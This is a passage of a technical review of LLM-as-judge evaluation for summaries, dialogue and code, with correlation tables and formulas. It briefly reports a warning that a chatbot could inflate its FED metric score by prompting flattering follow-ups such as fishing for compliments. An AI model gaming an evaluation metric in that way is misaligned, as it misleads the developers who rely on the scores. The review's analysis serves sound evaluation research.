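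Three crowdworkers then checked each sentence and each key fact. For the harder task of finding factual errors, they also saw arguments generated by Llama 3.1 70B for and against each sentence, along with a tentative decision. Such help can bias people. In an earlier dataset, where workers saw only one model's judgement, 95% of the wrong labels matched that judgement. With arguments for both sides, the labels had a balanced accuracy of 93% against the decisions of two experts, up from 80% in the earlier dataset.

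The table shows the Pearson correlations between four judges and these human labels.

| Judge | Faithfulness, English / Chinese | Completeness, English / Chinese | Conciseness, English / Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.60 / 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.60 / 0.54 | 0.72 / 0.65 | 0.62 / 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 / 0.41 | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.57 / 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.65 / 0.76 | 0.55 / 0.55 |

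No judge was best at everything, and all four were worse at checking faithfulness in Chinese than in English. Completeness was generally easiest, probably because the judge only has to look for a given fact in a short summary, while checking faithfulness means searching the whole document. The human raters also agreed more on key facts (alpha 0.79) than on factual errors (0.58). Using Llama to help with the labels does not seem to have favoured it as a judge, since its correlations for faithfulness were the lowest in both languages.

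These correlations may somewhat overstate how well a judge can compare current systems. One of the eight systems, the older model mT5, was faithful in only 12% of its English sentences, while six others scored between 83% and 89%. Any competent judge will rank mT5 last, and a group of very bad summaries raises a correlation even if the judge can't tell the good ones apart.

*LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 metrics and three small judges (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B and Linkbricks V6 32B) on seven datasets. The table gives Kendall's tau with human ratings of accuracy, which again means consistency with the source.

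| Dataset | Three judges | Best other metric |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.53 to 0.78 | 0.65 |
| QAGS, CNN and Daily Mail | 0.51 to 0.63 | 0.57 |
| QAGS, XSUM | 0.46 to 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Reddit posts | 0.20 to 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Scientific papers | −0.12 to 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Government reports | 0.00 to 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Patents | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.80 |

SummaC was the best metric on the scientific papers. It uses a smaller model to test whether the source's sentences entail the summary's. The judges did worst on coverage of government reports, with correlations between −0.31 and −0.06, while SummaC reached 0.58. A majority vote of the three judges helped on SummEval, where it reached 0.84 for accuracy, but it stayed at zero for coverage of the government reports.

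These rows are not all comparable. QAGS has only one summarisation system in each part, so its figures must describe individual summaries. The figures for SummEval, papers, reports and patents seem to describe rankings of whole systems, which usually produce higher scores. The patent results, for instance, fit a ranking of five systems, so the perfect score of 1.00 that two of the combined judges reached means only that they put five systems in the right order. For the papers and reports, which have 12 systems, random rankings would produce a tau with a standard deviation of about 0.22. The right-hand column reports whichever of about 20 metrics and variants did best, which differs between datasets and can't be known without human ratings.

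Nguyen and colleagues attribute the failures to length and say the average paper or report is about 27,000 words long. They list SummEval's articles at 2,160 words on average, but Narayanan measured a median of 2,180 characters for the same articles. Their lengths therefore appear to be in characters, and the true average for papers and reports is probably nearer 4,500 words. Nguyen and colleagues also used small judges. Min and colleagues included government reports and medical papers too, but used larger judges, and the correlations varied much less between fields. The evidence therefore supports caution about small judges on documents of several thousand words, but we can infer little from it about the large models of 2026.

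Short texts can also be hard to score automatically. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, studied hotel highlights, the one-line selling points that a model writes for the travel site trivago from hotel descriptions and reviews. One example is "Shop in the Mall of the Emirates thanks to the hotel's convenient location". For each of 120 highlights, they calculated the share of about 20 people who saw an error, then compared these shares with automatic scores. The share of a highlight's words that also appear in the description had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the human verdicts. An entailment model based on ModernBERT reached 0.67, but an older one reached only 0.08.

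Simple word overlap probably works here because faithful highlights tend to reuse the description's words, while invented ones add new words. It would fail on the bridge story's "six years" if the article used both "six" and "years" somewhere.

Schmidtová and colleagues tested judges on a harder task, marking the exact words that are wrong, so their results can't be compared with these correlations. GPT-4o marked far too many errors, often with nonsensical reasons. In the shorter descriptions, it marked 298 errors, while the two groups of people marked 144 and 161. By contrast, o3-mini marked very few errors, but those it marked were accurate.

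The human markings were poor too. Only 24% of the crowdworkers passed two attention checks with obvious errors, which Gemma 3 and o3-mini also passed. When staff examined a sample of the workers' markings, slightly more than half were on text with no real error. Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that no judge matched the agreement between people. Their figures support this less clearly for the shorter descriptions, where GPT-4o's markings overlapped with those of the two human groups (F1 scores of 0.27 and 0.29, where 1 is complete overlap) about as much as the groups' markings overlapped with each other (0.28). When people agree so little, comparing a judge with them can reveal that it marks too much or too little, but it can't show how accurate the judge is.

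### Experts and crowdworkers rate different things

Narayanan (November 2026) used SummEval's two groups of raters to test how much a judge's correlation with human ratings depends on who provided them. The judge, Qwen2.5 32B, received the article, the summary and one criterion, and its scores were weighted by probability, as in G-Eval. The table shows the judge's Pearson correlations with the human ratings alongside the correlations between the two human groups.

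| Correlation between | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 0.568 | 0.605 | 0.433 | 0.594 |
| Judge and crowd | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.073 |
| Experts and crowd | 0.040 | 0.006 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| One crowdworker and the other four | 0.627 | 0.628 | 0.618 | 0.613 |

This judge would look good in a study that used only expert ratings and useless in one that used only crowd ratings. The experts' own ratings predict the crowd's as badly as the judge's scores do, so the judge isn't the cause of the gap. A better judge doesn't close the gap either. Narayanan ran six sizes of the same model and averaged the correlations over the four qualities.

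| Judge size (billions of parameters) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with experts | 0.133 | 0.405 | 0.321 | 0.484 | 0.489 | 0.550 |
| Correlation with crowd | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.052 | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.039 |

One might suspect that the crowdworkers answered carelessly. But random answers would not correlate with one another, and each crowdworker's ratings correlate at more than 0.6 with the average of the other four. The standard measure of this consistency is reliability. If the ratings of two single raters correlate at R<sub>1</sub>, the average of k raters has a reliability of

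$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

For coherence, R<sub>1</sub> is 0.493 for the crowd and 0.559 for the experts, which gives a reliability R<sub>k</sub> of 0.83 for five crowdworkers and 0.79 for three experts. Researchers sometimes correct a judge's correlation for noise in the human ratings by dividing it by the square root of R<sub>k</sub>. This raises the judge's correlation with the experts from 0.568 to 0.64, but its correlation with the crowd only from 0.030 to 0.033, so noise in the crowd's ratings does not explain the judge's low correlation with them.

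Raters can be reliable, meaning consistent, and still rate the wrong thing. Suppose five people rate summaries by how interesting the news story is. They will largely agree, because most people find a palace guard's fall more interesting than a council budget. But they will give all 16 summaries of the guard story similar scores, whether the summaries are good or bad. Social scientists call this a problem of validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) attributes unreliability to random errors and invalidity to systematic ones, and argues that research on judges has paid too little attention to validity.

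Narayanan found a pattern of this kind by measuring how much of the variation in the scores depends on the system that wrote the summary. The statistic is

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g (\bar{x}_g - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

Here x̄ is the average of all scores, x̄<sub>g</sub> is the average for system g, and n<sub>g</sub> is the number of its summaries. η² is 0 if every system has the same average and 1 if the system alone determines the score. For the experts it was between 0.18 and 0.34, depending on the quality being rated. For the crowd it was between 0.006 and 0.012, compared with about 0.009 for shuffled ratings. When Narayanan grouped the summaries by article instead, the crowd's η² rose to between 0.11 and 0.16, well above the 0.06 expected by chance.

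The crowdworkers therefore responded to something that all summaries of an article share. Their ratings do not show which system is better, so they are unsuitable for comparing systems, however reliable they are. It is unknown what the crowdworkers responded to. Summary length does not explain their ratings, since its correlation with them was below 0.09. The crowdworkers also did not simply give one overall grade that the experts would share, because the two groups' overall ratings correlated at only 0.068.

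Differences in procedure may explain part of the gap between experts and crowdworkers, so these results do not show that crowdworkers are worse raters in general. The experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's first scores before the second. Their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between the rounds, while the crowdworkers, who rated only once, had an alpha of 0.49.

The study covers one dataset, one family of models and one prompt template. Narayanan examined 13 collections of human ratings and found that only SummEval allows this test on individual summaries, because most of the others either use a single group of raters or merge the ratings from different groups. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, also November 2026) partly addresses the narrow range of models by running Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B on the same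 summaries. For coherence, consistency and relevance, both judges again agreed far better with the experts than with the crowd.

### Why judges scored fluency so low

Fluency was the exception. On the 320 summaries that Haldar and colleagues held out for testing, the alpha between the judges' and experts' fluency scores was −0.419 for Gemma and −0.106 for Qwen. A negative alpha means more disagreement than expected by chance.

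The judges differed from the experts mainly by being too strict. The experts' median fluency rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries. Gemma matched the experts' score in only 13% of cases and Qwen in 25%, and both usually scored lower. Their rankings still correlated positively with the experts', with a Kendall's tau-b of 0.25 for Gemma and 0.30 for Qwen. Alpha counts a difference in strictness as disagreement, while tau ignores it, as with Judge X in the first section.

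The prompt may have caused some of the strictness. Under its definition of fluency, sentences should have "no formatting problems, capitalization errors or obviously ungrammatical sentences". But SummEval's summaries are entirely in lower case, with stray spaces before the full stops. A judge that applies this criterion literally should mark down almost every summary, whereas the experts evidently ignored the missing capitals.

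Haldar and colleagues tried to give their judges the same wording as the experts and believed they had, but the two groups may have worked from different definitions. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, the instructions to SummEval's annotators asked only whether individual sentences are "well-written and grammatically correct". That text doesn't mention capitals or formatting.

Chehbouni and colleagues found larger differences in three earlier papers that tested judges on SummEval's fluency ratings.

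| Who rated | Definition of fluency | Scale or choice |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval's annotators | Well-written, grammatically correct sentences | 1 to 5 |
| Judges in G-Eval | Grammar, spelling, punctuation, word choice and sentence structure | 1 to 3 |
| Judges in a second paper | The annotators' wording, but with "disfluency" as the lowest level | 1 to 5 and 1 to 100 |
| Judges in a third paper | None | 1 to 10, or the better of two |

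The annotators also saw five summaries of an article together, while the judges saw one or two. A low correlation can therefore mean that the judge can't recognise fluent text or that it was given a different task. Differences between the papers' results are equally hard to interpret. Giving the judge the annotators' actual instructions removes the difference in task as an explanation and takes no extra work.

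### Information that the score leaves out

Haldar and colleagues also asked whether a judge model's internal computations contain more information about a summary than its score does. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a list of several thousand numbers. Haldar and colleagues recorded the list at layer 53, out of 62 layers in Gemma and 64 in Qwen, just before the judge gave its score. A separate network called a sparse autoencoder then converted each list into features, only a few of which are active at a time.

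For each quality, they kept the features that were active unusually often on summaries with either high or low expert ratings, which left between 42 and 87 features. They then trained a simple regression, called a probe, on 1,280 summaries to predict the experts' median rating from these features, and tested it on the other 320. The table shows alpha with that median. The last column compares each expert with the median of the other two on all 1,600 summaries.

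| Quality | Gemma's score | Gemma's probe | Qwen's score | Qwen's probe | Single expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.681 | 0.590 | 0.683 | 0.601 |
| Consistency | 0.639 | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.694 | 0.749 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.558 | −0.106 | 0.600 | 0.571 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.538 | 0.521 | 0.592 | 0.416 |

The probe beat the score in seven of eight cases, though the gains for relevance were small enough to be noise. Several probes also agreed more closely with the experts' median than a single expert did. That comparison favours the probes, because a median of three people is steadier than a median of two.

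Part of the improvement comes from training on human ratings. A probe can learn that these experts gave nearly everything a 5 for fluency, but a prompted judge isn't given that information. To test this, Haldar and colleagues trained a similar regression on the judge's score alone. Its predictions matched the experts' ratings better than the raw score did but worse than the probe on the features did, so the features seem to contain information missing from the score. The autoencoder contributed little, since probes on the full lists of numbers did almost as well.

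The training and test summaries cover the same articles and come from the same systems, so a probe could improve its predictions by identifying the system instead of assessing the text. Haldar and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain the result. They reason that such a probe should predict all four qualities about equally well with any set of features, but features chosen for a particular quality always worked better than the combined features for all four. They did not test whether the judge uses these features to produce its score.

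The judges also separate the four qualities better than the crowd does. Haldar and colleagues measured this by treating each pair of qualities as two raters of the same summaries. The crowd's ratings had an average alpha of 0.45, so a summary rated high on one quality tended to be rated high on the others. The average was 0.05 for the experts, 0.10 for Gemma and 0.06 for Qwen. Gemma's average is close to the experts', but it groups the qualities differently. The experts' ratings for consistency and fluency tend to match (0.43), while Gemma's tend to disagree (−0.42). Gemma's ratings for coherence and fluency tend to match (0.53), but the experts' do not (−0.17). A low coherence score from Gemma may therefore partly reflect faults that the experts would count under fluency or not count at all.

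## Dialogue: comparison with human ratings

References are even less useful for dialogue than for summaries, because equally good replies may share no words. If a user tells a chatbot, "They've closed the harbour bridge, so my drive to work takes an hour," good replies include "That sounds exhausting. Could you take the ferry?", "Did they say when it will reopen?" and "I'd be working from home by now." If the second is the reference, the nonsensical "Did they say when it will rain?" matches six of its seven words, while the other two good replies match none.

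*USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) found a similar problem on Topical-Chat, a collection of two-person conversations about interesting facts. A meaningless string of the collection's ten most common tokens, used as the reply every time, scored 25.6 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference. A chatbot trained on the collection scored 3.6 points lower.

Word-overlap metrics agree more closely with human ratings when the chatbots are poor. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) compared 23 metrics on ten sets of human ratings. METEOR, an overlap metric that also accepts synonyms, had a Spearman correlation of 0.39 with the ratings on Topical-Chat, where the replies came from simple systems. On three sets with replies from stronger systems, its correlation was at most 0.18. Yeh and colleagues suggest that overlap metrics can detect replies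 full of irrelevant words but can't rank better replies.

### Grading a reply or a whole conversation

To grade a reply without a reference, a judge reads the conversation so far and the reply. If the chatbot had a fact to discuss or a persona (a few sentences about the character it plays), the prompt includes that too. Liu and colleagues had G-Eval grade replies on four qualities.

| Quality | What it asks |
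|---|---|
| Naturalness | Would a person say this? |
| Coherence | Does the reply follow from the conversation so far? |
| Engagingness | Is the reply interesting or dull? |
| Groundedness | Does the reply use the supplied fact? |

Groundedness differs from the faithfulness of a summary because a reply can count as grounded if it uses the supplied fact, even if it also makes a false claim. For example, if the supplied fact is that rust closed the bridge, the reply "Rust closed it, and the mayor has resigned" can count as grounded even if the mayor is still in office. Groundedness also overlaps with engagingness. G-Eval's prompt gives the top engagingness score to a reply that is very interesting "or presents an interesting fact", so repeating the supplied fact can raise both scores.

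Some faults, such as contradicting an earlier statement or never exploring a topic in depth, only show up over a whole conversation. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) presents human ratings, now known as the FED dataset, of 124 conversations between a person and the chatbot Meena, the chatbot Mitsuku or another person. Five crowdworkers rated three replies from each conversation and then the whole conversation, without knowing which system had taken part. The table shows the average overall ratings out of 5.

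| | Mitsuku | Meena | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single replies | 3.81 | 4.19 | 3.85 |
| Whole conversations | 3.10 | 4.11 | 4.60 |

Meena's single replies also scored higher than the humans' on all eight specific qualities, yet the human conversations were clearly better. Mehri and Eskenazi point out that a weaker reply can lead to a better conversation later. For example, "Did they say when it will reopen?" is not interesting, but it gives the user something to answer. Averaging the scores of single replies is therefore a poor substitute for grading the whole conversation.

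The crowdworkers probably agreed less than the published figures suggest. For most qualities, each worker's ratings correlated at about 0.7 to 0.8 with the average. But Mehri and Eskenazi computed these correlations after removing the rating furthest from the average of the five if it was more than half a standard deviation away. Whenever the five ratings differ at all, the furthest is at least 0.89 standard deviations away, so this rule always removes it.

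### Two metrics from 2020

USR combines several scores from RoBERTa, a language model that predicts hidden words. Mehri and Eskenazi further trained RoBERTa on the conversations. To measure naturalness, they then hid each word of a reply in turn and added up the log-probabilities the model gave to the hidden words.

For the other qualities, they trained the model to tell the real next reply from a randomly chosen one. A reply's score is the probability the model gives that it is real. This score measures coherence when the model is given the conversation, and measures whether the reply uses the fact when the model is given only the fact. It can also detect dull replies. "That's nice" fits almost any conversation, so it appears among both the real and the random replies, and the model gives it a probability of around 50%.

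A regression fitted to human ratings combines these scores into one for overall quality. Mehri and Eskenazi still call USR unsupervised because RoBERTa was not trained on human ratings.

The FED metric, from the same paper as the FED dataset, instead estimates how a user would react. It uses DialoGPT, a model trained on 147 million conversation-like exchanges from Reddit. For each quality, Mehri and Eskenazi wrote a few positive and negative follow-up remarks. The score is

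$$\text{score}(c,r) = \sum_{i=1}^{|p|} D(c+r,\,p_i) - \sum_{j=1}^{|n|} D(c+r,\,n_j)$$

Here c is the conversation, r is the reply, p and n are the sets of positive and negative remarks, and D is the log-probability that DialoGPT gives to a remark following the reply. To score how interesting a reply is, the remarks might be "Wow! Very interesting." and "That's really boring." Suppose their log-probabilities are −9 and −12 after one reply, and −11 and −10 after another. The first reply scores 3, which means the positive remark is about 20 times as likely as the negative one. The second scores −1, because the negative remark is more likely.

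The best version reached a Spearman correlation of 0.209 with the overall ratings of single replies and 0.443 with those of whole conversations. It did much better on whether a reply is interesting (0.408) than on whether a conversation is consistent (0.116). Mehri and Eskenazi attribute the low consistency result to DialoGPT's training data, since Reddit users rarely comment on consistency. They also warn that a chatbot could raise its score by prompting the right follow-up, for example by fishing for compliments. *Open-Domain Dialog Evaluation using Follow-Ups Likelihood* (2022) simplified the method by adding up the log-probabilities of one fixed set of remarks.

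### G-Eval on single replies

For the Topical-Chat ratings, Mehri and Eskenazi took 60 conversations and collected six replies to each, 360 in total. Four of the six came from one model with different settings for choosing words, one was the original human reply, and a person wrote the sixth for the study. Three dialogue researchers rated each reply after a practice round and a discussion of the instructions.

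In 2023, G-Eval reached an average Spearman correlation of 0.588 with these ratings with GPT-4 as the judge and 0.585 with GPT-3.5. USR reached 0.403, and the trained evaluator UniEval reached 0.417. Because GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 performed almost equally well, Liu and colleagues conclude that the test is relatively easy for G-Eval.

We can check this against the human raters. If the ratings of two researchers correlate at r, the ratings of a fourth researcher should correlate with the average of the other three at

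$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{3r}{\sqrt{3+6r}}$$

The last column of the table gives this estimate, and the others give Pearson correlations.

| Quality | UniEval | G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | G-Eval with GPT-4 | Another researcher (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.455 | 0.532 | 0.549 | 0.60 |
| Coherence | 0.602 | 0.519 | 0.594 | 0.66 |
| Engagingness | 0.573 | 0.660 | 0.627 | 0.68 |
| Groundedness | 0.577 | 0.586 | 0.531 | 0.79 |

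GPT-4 came close to the level of another researcher on the first three qualities. It fell far short on groundedness, even though this seems the most objective of the four and the researchers agreed on it most, so the test was not easy in every respect. UniEval looks much stronger here than in the Spearman figures, and it beat GPT-4 on coherence and groundedness.

However, the test is easy in that a judge that could only recognise the human replies would still show a positive correlation. The newly written human replies averaged 4.80 out of 5 for overall quality, while the model's replies averaged between 2.29 and 2.76. The original human replies averaged 4.25, which Mehri and Eskenazi suggest is because their writers cared more about the whole conversation than about each reply.

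They also collected ratings for 300 replies from PersonaChat, in which each speaker has a persona. Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, criticise the low agreement on some of these qualities. Two researchers' ratings of whether a reply is understandable correlated at only 0.298. But at least 92% of each system's ratings were "understandable", which leaves little variation for a correlation to measure.

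### Why good scores on replies didn't carry over

Yeh and colleagues found that most metrics did best on the data they were designed for. The table shows Spearman correlations with overall ratings for three of the metrics they tested and for LLM-Eval, the single-prompt method described earlier. Lin and Chen ran LLM-Eval with Claude 1.3.

| Ratings | USR | FED metric | DynaEval | LLM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
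| Topical-Chat, single replies | 0.423 | −0.135 | −0.022 | 0.583 |
| FED dataset, single replies | 0.117 | 0.095 | 0.323 | 0.509 |
| FED dataset, whole conversations | 0.062 | 0.320 | 0.547 | 0.714 |
| DSTC9, whole conversations | 0.020 | 0.120 | 0.101 | 0.165 |

USR was the best of the 23 metrics on Topical-Chat but almost useless on whole conversations. Yeh and colleagues give two main reasons. Metrics such as USR measure whether a single reply fits and don't score qualities such as depth or consistency. Many were also trained on short conversations, so they struggled with longer ones. Conversation length doesn't explain USR's result, because the conversations in Topical-Chat are longer than those in the FED dataset (an average of 236 words before the reply, compared with 87). Unfamiliar data and stronger chatbots probably contributed too.

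DynaEval shows the opposite pattern, as its method helped on the FED conversations but not on the Topical-Chat replies. It represents the links between all the utterances in a conversation as a graph and learns to tell well-formed conversations from deliberately damaged ones.

LLM-Eval did better than the other three on every set, without training on dialogue ratings. Its best result, 0.714, partly reflects large differences between the FED conversations, which make them easier to rank. The average ratings of Mitsuku, Meena and the humans differ by up to 1.5 points for whole conversations but by less than 0.4 for single replies.

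DSTC9 has 2,200 conversations between real users and more advanced chatbots. On this dataset, LLM-Eval's scores had a correlation of only 0.165 with human ratings. FlowScore, the best metric in Yeh and colleagues' comparison, did no better on single conversations (0.140). But when they averaged FlowScore's scores for each of about 20 chatbots, the correlation with the chatbots' average human ratings was 0.900.

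The choice of model also mattered. On newer ratings of Topical-Chat and PersonaChat replies, LLM-Eval averaged 0.384 with Claude 1.3, 0.350 with ChatGPT and 0.297 with text-davinci-003. Claude's average fell to 0.328 when Lin and Chen let it choose tokens partly at random. G-Eval's method did better at a high temperature, but it averages many answers.

Lin and Chen also tested whether a reference helps. Over six sets of ratings, the average correlation on the 0 to 100 scale was 0.470 without a reference and 0.471 with one, but the effect varied widely between datasets. Adding a reference lowered the correlation from 0.618 to 0.459 on replies from ConvAI2, a dataset based on PersonaChat, and raised it from 0.418 to 0.499 on replies to Twitter messages. The correlation may fall because the judge, like word-overlap metrics, gives good replies lower scores when they differ from the reference.

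### Fluent conversations with contradictions

The ratings described so far are of chatbots that often made obvious mistakes. *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2024) argues that such data makes judges look better than they are. For the paper, three experts rated 100 conversations from SODA, a dataset in which GPT-3.5 wrote both sides. The experts found no problems with fluency but judged 12 conversations incoherent.

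In one of these, a speaker plans to move back to their home country, then tells their partner that the two of them won't be in different countries, and later invites the partner to visit. The experts gave the dialogue 2 out of 5 overall, while GPT-4 gave it 5 and marked it as coherent.

The experts marked 12 of the 100 conversations as incoherent. GPT-4, given the same guidelines, marked six, and only two of those were among the experts' 12. It therefore agreed with the experts on 86 conversations, while a judge that called everything coherent would have agreed on 88. GPT-3.5 marked only one conversation as incoherent, which the experts had also marked. Its correlation with the experts was higher than GPT-4's (0.27 against 0.17), even though it missed 11 of the 12. For a developer who wants to find contradictions, the share that the judge catches is more informative than the correlation.

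The highest correlation with the experts' overall ratings was 0.381, from GPT-4 with LLM-Eval's prompt. This is far below the 0.714 on the FED conversations, but part of the drop is expected because most of the SODA conversations were good.

GPT-4 also used knowledge that the experts had set aside. In one conversation, a speaker wants to patent a catalytic converter they say they invented. GPT-4 marked this down as a commonsense error because catalytic converters already exist. The experts didn't count it as one, but a user who needed accurate advice might want it flagged.

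*SODA-EVAL* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2024) then presented a much larger test built from the same source. GPT-4 listed the faults in each of 122,648 replies from 10,000 conversations, then rated the reply from 1 to 5. It found no fault in about 75% of the replies. The most common fault was incoherence (7%), followed by lack of engagement (6.5%), as in replies like "ok".

A smaller manual analysis compared the faults in 100 SODA conversations with those an earlier study had found in chatbots from before 2022. Irrelevant replies were the most common problem in the older chatbots, at 48%, but were almost absent from SODA. Incoherence was about as common in both (15% and 14%).

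GPT-4's labels needed checking because of its poor record on incoherence. Human annotators accepted 86% of its decisions about faults in a sample of 200 replies, although their agreement with each other was modest (kappa 0.36). On another 100 replies, GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.73 with the average of five people's ratings. The correlation rose to 0.82 after those people saw GPT-4's list of faults and could change their ratings. The 0.73 figure is fairer, because the list may have swayed people towards GPT-4's view.

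These results are better than the two out of 12 in the earlier test, perhaps partly because the tasks differed. In SODA-EVAL, GPT-4 rated one reply at a time after describing the reply's faults, whereas in the earlier test it scored a whole conversation without explaining its scores.

Other models did poorly on the new test. GPT-3.5's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.298 with GPT-4's, compared with 0.560 with the human ratings of single replies in the FED dataset. For Phi-3-mini, a small open model, the correlation with GPT-4's ratings rose from 0.297 to 0.594 after training on SODA-EVAL. But with the human ratings in FED, the same training raised Phi-3-mini's correlation only from 0.449 to 0.491 and lowered Llama 3 8B's from 0.504 to 0.450.

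All these judges are now old, and the 2024 results may understate what current ones can do, especially reasoning models.

### Goals, safety and the user's own opinion

The FED and SODA conversations are casual chat, and Mehri and Eskenazi leave open whether their metric would work for conversations with a practical goal. A booking assistant can be natural, coherent and engaging but still reserve a table for the wrong day. To detect this error, a judge needs to know what the user wanted and what the assistant booked.

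Users know whether they got what they wanted, so another option is to ask them to rate their own conversations. Ji and colleagues asked crowdworkers to chat with a system for at least ten messages and then rate that conversation from 0 to 100 on seven statements, such as whether the chatbot "kept being repetitive". Each worker talked to five normal chatbots and one that gave random, garbled replies. Ji and colleagues discarded workers who didn't rate the garbled one significantly lower, which removed 31% of the workers in the first run and 44% in the second. The two runs' results correlated at 0.969.

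That figure is for the average scores of whole chatbots, not single ratings. But the method offers a more direct target for judges than ratings by outsiders who read a transcript. It can also test whether the usual criteria matter to users. Giving the chatbots a persona did not improve their ratings as expected, although using one counts in a reply's favor in the PersonaChat ratings.

Safety needs its own test cases. Fewer than 0.5% of the replies in SODA-EVAL contain antisocial content, because the SODA conversations had already been filtered. A judge could miss every such reply with almost no effect on its correlation with human ratings. HealthBench instead has separate criteria for particular safety failures.

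## Code: comparison with test results

A unit test runs a program on a fixed input and compares its output with the correct one, so researchers can use a set of tests to label thousands of programs as right or wrong without human raters. This makes test results a firmer standard for evaluating model judges than ratings of summaries or dialogue, on which people often disagree.

Tests also avoid a weakness of comparing code with a reference program, which is that a correct program can look very different from the reference. *CODEJUDGE* (Tong and Zhang, 2024) compares several functions that should sort the letters within each word of a sentence. One never joins the sorted letters back into words, so it crashes, yet it scores 0.779 on BLEU against the reference. A correct function that builds the words letter by letter scores only 0.231.

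But many tasks have no tests, and some are hard to test. To test code that collects data from websites, for example, someone must build stand-ins for those websites. Existing tests can also be weak. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) checked CoderEval, a benchmark with 230 Java and 230 Python problems. In 59 problems, the benchmark's own solution failed the tests. In another 27, a function passed although it did nothing or only returned a fixed value such as zero. Passing the tests also doesn't show that code is readable or fits the rest of a codebase.

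### Scoring from the task description

*ICE-Score* (2023) adapts G-Eval to code. The judge, GPT-3.5, reads the problem, the program, a list of steps and one criterion (usefulness or functional correctness), then gives a score from 0 to 4. For correctness, the prompt tells the judge to consider unit tests, but the method doesn't run any. A reference program is optional.

ICE-Score sets the temperature to 0 and takes a single answer. This takes less computation than G-Eval's 20 samples, but it omits the averaging that G-Eval uses to separate similar responses. It can also miss large differences. Without a reference, it gave 2.0 to both the letter-sorting function that crashes and a function with an empty body. *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025) calls this approach "Direct Assess" and reports more accurate scores from combining several strategies.

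### CodeJudge on a function with a bug

Tong and Zhang's method, CodeJudge, makes the judge look for faults before it decides. Suppose the task is to return the average number of cars that crossed the harbour bridge per day, or 0 if the list of daily counts is empty. A model writes this Python function:

```python
def average_cars(counts):
    return sum(counts) / len(counts)
```

For the counts 120 and 80 it correctly returns 100. For an empty list it divides by zero and crashes.

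CodeJudge has one procedure for yes-or-no verdicts and another for graded scores. For a yes-or-no verdict, the judge lists what the task requires, works through the code and reports anything missing. In a good analysis, the judge would report that the function averages the counts correctly but doesn't return 0 for an empty list. A new prompt then gives the judge only this analysis and asks whether the code is correct according to it. The answer should be "No", which becomes a score of 0. The code would also fail a test with an empty list.

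The analysis prompt also includes an instruction not to write a corrected version of the code. Without it, a judge may credit the code for the judge's own fix, as in an example from Tong and Zhang. With a chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-3.5 identified a function as empty, wrote a working version itself, and then concluded that the code met the requirements.

For a graded score, the judge picks faults from a fixed list, and the software subtracts points for each one.

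| Severity | Faults | Points subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Missing import, no error message for unexpected input, inefficiency | 0 |
| Small | Edge case not handled | 5 |
| Major | Logic error | 50 |
| Fatal | Undefined function or variable, unfinished code | 100 |

If n<sub>S</sub>, n<sub>M</sub> and n<sub>F</sub> are the numbers of small, major and fatal faults, the score is

$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{5n_S + 50n_M + 100n_F}{100}\right)$$

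The empty list is an edge case, so the function scores 0.95. The verdict of 0 and the score of 0.95 are both reasonable, because the function is wrong but takes one extra line to fix. But the graded score depends heavily on how the judge labels the bug. Labeling it a logic error lowers the score to 0.50, and labeling it a missing error message raises the score to 1. Tong and Zhang chose the point values because they gave the best correlation on 32 programming tasks.

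The table shows how often three methods agreed with test results when GPT-3.5 was the judge. In each cell, the first figure is without a reference program and the second is with one.

| Method | HumanEval-X (introductory) | APPS (competition problems) | BigCodeBench (many library calls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain yes-or-no question | 65.2% / 76.0% | 40.3% / 52.7% | 41.7% / 65.8% |
| ICE-Score | 62.5% / 70.9% | 52.0% / 60.0% | 46.5% / 66.9% |
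| CodeJudge | 73.1% / 80.6% | 57.0% / 68.3% | 54.6% / 74.6% |

Without a reference, CodeJudge's verdicts correlated with the test results at 0.502, 0.153 and 0.317 on the three datasets. (Kendall's, Spearman's and Pearson's correlations are equal when both variables have only two values.) CodeJudge was the best method in 2024 but was of little use on competition problems. Asking the plain question gave even worse results there. For comparison, a judge that always gives the more common answer is right at least half the time.

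A reference program raised CodeJudge's accuracy by 7 to 20 points. But it lowered CodeJudge's Kendall correlation from 0.538 to 0.457 on CoNaLa, a set of short Python tasks for which developers had rated each program's usefulness from 0 to 4. Tong and Zhang suspect that the judge gave too much weight to differences from the reference.

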